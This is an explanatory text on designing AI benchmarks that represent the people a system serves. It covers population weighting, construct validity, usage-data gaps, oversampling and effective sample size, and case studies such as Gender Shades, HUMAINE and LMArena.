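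Simulation is still useful for testing that doesn't depend on how a particular group behaves. For example, a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations after every change to an agent to check that it still issues refunds correctly. Before making claims about real users, the developer needs to test with people, and should recruit most heavily from the groups whose behavior simulated users match worst. Some of those people will not be on the websites used to recruit research participants. Finding them through libraries, clinics or community groups costs more per person, but a larger online sample would not make up for leaving them out.

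## How can a benchmark represent the people and tasks an AI system serves?

Recruiting people to test a chatbot takes weeks or months, and companies often release new models before the study is finished. Developers and buyers therefore compare models mainly by benchmark scores, which take hours to produce. A score is a good guide to how well a model serves its users only if the benchmark's questions resemble what they ask and its scoring gives each group of users the right weight.

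The right amount depends on whom the benchmark is supposed to represent. Suppose a health service wants to offer a chatbot to every adult in the country and tests it on questions typical of three age groups (all figures are invented):

| Age group | Good answers | Share of current users | Share of all adults | Share of seriously ill adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 92% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
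| 35–54 | 88% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| 55 and over | 76% | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| **Overall score** | | **89.2%** | **85.0%** | **80.6%** |

The answers are the same in every column, and all three overall scores are correct. The company that makes the chatbot may care most about its current users. The health service has to serve everyone, so 85.0% is the better figure for its decision. A safety regulator might look first at the people a bad answer could hurt most.

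Weighting by current users can hide poor answers, because people who get them may stop using the chatbot and then count for less. If half of the older users left, the score would rise from 89.2% to 89.9% without any answer getting better.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A benchmark can include the right people and still test the wrong thing. Nobody can observe "good medical advice" directly, so researchers infer it from something they can score, such as answers to exam questions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the underlying quality a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which the score reflects it.

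Their clearest example of a mismatch comes from American hospitals, which use software to pick patients for programs that give extra help to those with complex conditions and the greatest needs. Many of the models ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. This was a poor measure of need because Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally sick white patients. One model may have predicted costs well, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

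Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to an imaginary benchmark that uses questions from a licensing exam to measure medical advice.

| Aspect | What to ask | A possible problem with the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A model that doctors find useless gets a top score |
| Content validity | Does the test cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The exam supplies every symptom, but patients leave some out |
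| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other sound measures? | Doctors who read real conversations rank the models differently |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores also reflect something unrelated? | Models lose marks for formatting an answer wrongly |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related outcomes? | Patients who use the top model choose no better care |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what researchers have good reason to expect? | Removing a vital symptom leaves the score unchanged |
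| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on the scores? | Companies train models for the exam and neglect conversation |

In the British medical trial, the models named relevant conditions far more often on their own than people did when using them, so the models' results alone were a poor predictor of how well people would do with their help.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. An exam may test reasonably well whether a model knows which drugs interact, but poorly whether the model helps a patient who describes symptoms vaguely.

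Benchmark makers often leave such questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which 29 experts read papers presented at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

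Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% chose any of their questions at random from a defined set. At least 27% relied wholly or partly on data that were easy to get. Using such data can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the review describes a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

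These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Records of what people ask

To choose tasks at random, a benchmark's makers need a sampling frame, a list or record of everything they could choose. AI companies hold the best records of chatbot use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that public datasets overrepresent casual use. In a pilot project, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's users but collected the data itself.

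*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of ChatGPT's use. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and the summer of 2025. Software removed personal details and language models sorted the messages, so no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concerned programming.

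A benchmark's makers could copy these proportions, but they would also copy the gaps in the record. It excludes:

- people under 18, by their own account of their age
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- deleted conversations, and accounts that were closed or banned
- business, enterprise and education plans

Some of these gaps affect particular tasks. Many people who want help with schoolwork are under 18, so the record is a weak basis for a tutoring benchmark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its consumer data understate use in education and at work. People may also be more likely to delete conversations about illness, debt or crime, where a bad answer can do the most harm.

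If one person sends 100 messages and another sends one, a random sample of messages will represent the first person 100 times as heavily. Chatterji and colleagues therefore drew two further samples from about 130,000 users. One reflected how much each person wrote, which suits a benchmark of the average answer. The other took at most six messages from anyone, which brings it closer to the experience of the average user.

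One company's usage data is also a poor guide to another's users. In an earlier study of Claude, 33% of work-related conversations were about programming, roughly eight times ChatGPT's share. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to different users and partly to the Claude study's focus on work.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. It shows that the mix of uses in a sample can depend on when the sample is taken. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, which could easily have missed such a peak or exaggerated it.

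The same report links about 9,700 survey responses to Claude usage data. Women made up 12% of respondents, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period. A benchmark based on these respondents would mostly reflect what is wanted by men who use Claude often, many of them programmers.

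User populations also change quickly. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 and over increased their share of ChatGPT messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but the data still cover only individual accounts and leave out the programming tool Codex. Usage records also can't show what non-users would ask, so the makers of the health service's chatbot would need other sources too, such as calls to the service's telephone advice line.

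### Small groups and overall scores

Once they have a record, the makers divide it into strata, which are subsets that they sample separately, such as medication questions from people over 55. Without strata, a small group can almost vanish from the results. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 60% of requests from a group that makes up 5% of users and to 89.5% of everyone else's:

0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 89.5 = 88.0

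An overall score of 88% doesn't show that the system fails this group 40% of the time. It also gives a developer little reason to fix the problem. Raising the group's score to 89.5% would add 1.5 points to the overall score, but so would raising everyone else's score by about 1.6 points, which may be much easier.

A benchmark that reports results by group needs enough questions from each group. If a group makes 5% of requests, a proportional sample of 1,000 would include 50 from that group, and a score of 60% on those 50 would have a margin of error of 13.6 points. The benchmark's makers can oversample the group, which means deliberately including more of its requests than its share. With 250 requests from this group and 750 from the rest, the margin falls to 6.1 points.

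The makers then have to undo the oversampling when they calculate the overall score, or the small group would count for a quarter of it. They do this by giving each result a weight:

weight = the group's share of the target population / its share of the sample

Here each result from the small group gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, and each of the others gets 0.95 / 0.75 = 1.27.

### What weighting costs

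Researchers can also use weights to correct an unrepresentative sample after collecting it, a method known as post-stratification. Suppose a group makes up 55% of a chatbot's users but only 100 of the 1,000 people who answered a survey. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.55 / 0.10 = 5.5, and each of the other 900 gets 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The weights add up to 550 for the group and 450 for everyone else, so the group makes up 55% of the weighted sample.

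The result now depends heavily on 100 people. If individual scores have a variance of σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. An ordinary average of n scores has a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

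In this example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 100 × 5.5² + 900 × 0.5² = 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,250 ≈ 308, less than a third of the actual sample size. For a success rate of 80%, the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

Careful recruitment avoids most of this loss. If the survey had included 500 people from each side, the weights would have been 1.1 and 0.9, and the effective sample size would have been 990. Oversampling the 5% group in the previous example also loses fairly little precision in the overall score. It reduces the effective sample size for that score from 1,000 to about 824, but more than halves the margin of error for the group itself.

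Weighting can't make the 100 people typical of their group. If they all came from a website for paid research and many people in the group rarely go online, weighting would count the opinions of an unrepresentative sample 5.5 times.

### Who writes the questions?

A usage record may show that 10% of messages are requests for tutoring, but for privacy reasons it usually can't include the messages themselves. Someone has to write the benchmark's questions, and people outside a group may guess wrongly what its members ask or how they phrase it. The benchmark's makers can have members of each group write questions, then have other members answer them without seeing the answer key. If the members answering a question disagree about the answer, the question needs rewriting.

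In *Global PIQA*, the questions that speakers of each language wrote exposed gaps in models' local knowledge that the translated questions missed. But those speakers were researchers, who may not know what a farmer or a market trader would ask a chatbot, and including a cross-section of a community is harder than including its language.

Finally, a benchmark's makers should publish the score for every group along with the overall score. A health service and a chatbot company could then each apply their own weights, and anyone could update the weights when the users change, without running the test again.

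### Gender Shades

The best-known benchmark built around small groups comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used photographs of faces to test three commercial programs in 2017. The programs labeled each face as male or female. They classify people rather than help them, but the same method can be used to test AI answers.

Existing collections of faces were unsuitable. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, 79.6% had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin. With so few, the margin of error on a program's error rate for this group can be about 20 percentage points.

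Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of seats and where the population was mostly darker-skinned or mostly lighter-skinned. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, while darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each made up between 23.3% and 30.3%.

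The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. A benchmark's balance affects how much this disparity raises the overall error rate. A hypothetical program that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 2.3% on a benchmark with IJB-A's share of darker-skinned women and 8.0% on the new one. Reporting the four groups separately would reveal the disparity on either benchmark, but only the new one has enough faces to measure it well.

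Nearly all the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people from the European ones, so differences in photography could have contributed to the gap. South Africa's parliament had substantial numbers of both, so researchers can check for the gap within one country's portraits. The portraits also have steady lighting and cooperative subjects, so the error rates may not hold for ordinary snapshots.

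The researchers sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within about seven months. A repeat of the test in August 2018 compared the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups:

| Program | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
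| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

The companies did not have the benchmark's images during this period, so they could not have trained their programs on them. The repeat test also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, similar to the first results for the other three companies. This suggests that public exposure helped bring about those three companies' improvements. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much their programs had improved without public exposure.

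### HUMAINE

Prolific, which supplied participants for many of the studies described earlier, built a benchmark that compares chatbots by demographic group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to judge 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four aspects such as communication style.

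The researchers recruited people from 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. They used a statistical model to estimate how each trait shifted people's preferences and weighted the results to match census data.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but preferences varied with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

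Some movement in the rankings is inevitable because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the researchers recruited similar numbers for every group, so chance should affect all three traits about equally and can't easily explain why the figure for age was twice as large as the others. However, participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked the models differently because they asked about different things.

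The ranking can't show whether older people get worse answers. It uses a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their skills:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), where η = A's skill − B's skill

ν controls how often people declare a tie. Suppose the two models have skills of 1.0 and 0.8 and ν is 0.23. A then wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 36% and the rest are ties. If both models serve older people much worse, with skills of 0.5 and 0.3, η is still 0.2 and every percentage stays the same. HUMAINE can help an older person choose between chatbots, but measuring a gap between groups takes a score with a fixed meaning, such as the share of tasks completed.

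Even a benchmark of this size has little data on some groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzes a later version of the data, restricted to 15 models. The largest ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Fifteen models make 105 possible pairs, so the smallest group cast an average of 13 votes per pair. The statistical model's ranking for that group therefore depends heavily on other groups' votes.

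Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples matter. It has released the data, which lets others check the findings.

### Sites where anyone can vote

The main alternative to HUMAINE is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Collecting votes this way costs little and produces a constant supply of new questions. But the voters are self-selected, and because they are anonymous, nobody can weight their votes to match a population. More votes from the same kinds of people narrow the ranking's margin of error, but the ranking may still not hold for other people.

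Petrova and colleagues also criticize the site because visitors can vote after very little conversation and companies have privately tested models there without disclosing it. Their own results show that if most votes on a site came from people under 35, Magistral Medium would look like one of the best chatbots available. That would mislead a buyer choosing a chatbot for a retirement home.

Self-selected voters may be good enough for a company that wants to know enthusiasts' preferred model, but they are a poor basis for a claim about users in general.

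### Crude labels, leaked questions and bad scoring

Any benchmark that reports results by group needs labels, which can hide differences within a group. "Asian" covers people with many languages and backgrounds, and "55 and over" groups a working accountant with a 90-year-old who has poor eyesight. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones. Their scale also had a weakness, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

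"Gender Shades" grouped faces by skin type, a trait that could plausibly affect how a camera and a program handle a face. A chatbot benchmark can similarly group people by dialect, reading level or the device they type on. Broad labels such as ethnicity are still useful for detecting a problem whose cause is unknown, but dividing these labels more finely soon leaves too few people in each combination of traits.

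Publishing a benchmark can put its questions into the text that companies use to train new models, which may then answer from memory. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and checking regularly for leaks. They cite GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, on which models scored significantly higher than on similar new questions written by researchers. Leaks can also distort comparisons between groups. If websites copy a benchmark's English questions more often than its Swahili ones, English scores will rise more and the gap will appear to widen.

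Keeping a benchmark's questions private protects it only partly, since an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test its model. Benchmark makers can also replace some of the questions every year. To keep scores comparable, they need to test the same models on both the old and new questions and adjust for any difference in difficulty.

The most serious objection is that a balanced sample doesn't make the scoring valid. The hospital software would have been just as unfair if its developers had tested it on equal numbers of Black and white patients and scored it by how well it predicted cost. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges that draws on Jacobs and Wallach's work, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Adding people reduces the random errors but not the systematic ones.

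In HUMAINE, participants comparing models on trust, ethics and safety declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may never have tested their safety. Petrova and colleagues conclude that measuring such qualities requires specially designed situations. They also cite research showing that people who rate answers tend to overlook factual errors and favor a confident tone, tendencies that demographic weighting would not correct.

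### When to use a benchmark and when to audit the product

A benchmark is well suited to tracking change. Running the same questions on each new model shows whether a group's scores are rising and whether they are catching up with everyone else's. A benchmark can also help buyers rule out models that do badly on the tasks or languages their users need.

Most benchmarks test a model without the product around it. HUMAINE reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, and used default settings. Its participants therefore did not encounter the stored memories, usage limits or standing instructions that can change an answer in ordinary use. Amazon's Rufus ignored product pages when shoppers left out a verb, and Claude Code lost track of its reasoning in old sessions. An auditor could find either fault only by using the product as its customers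 did.

An auditor can combine the two methods by entering a benchmark's questions into the finished product. Suppose answers to older people's questions score 85% when the questions are sent directly to the model and 78% in the app, while answers to younger people's questions score 90% both ways. The model accounts for 5 points of the 12-point gap in the app, and something in the product adds the other 7. The auditor can then switch off memory, change the subscription plan or start a new conversation to see which change raises the score.
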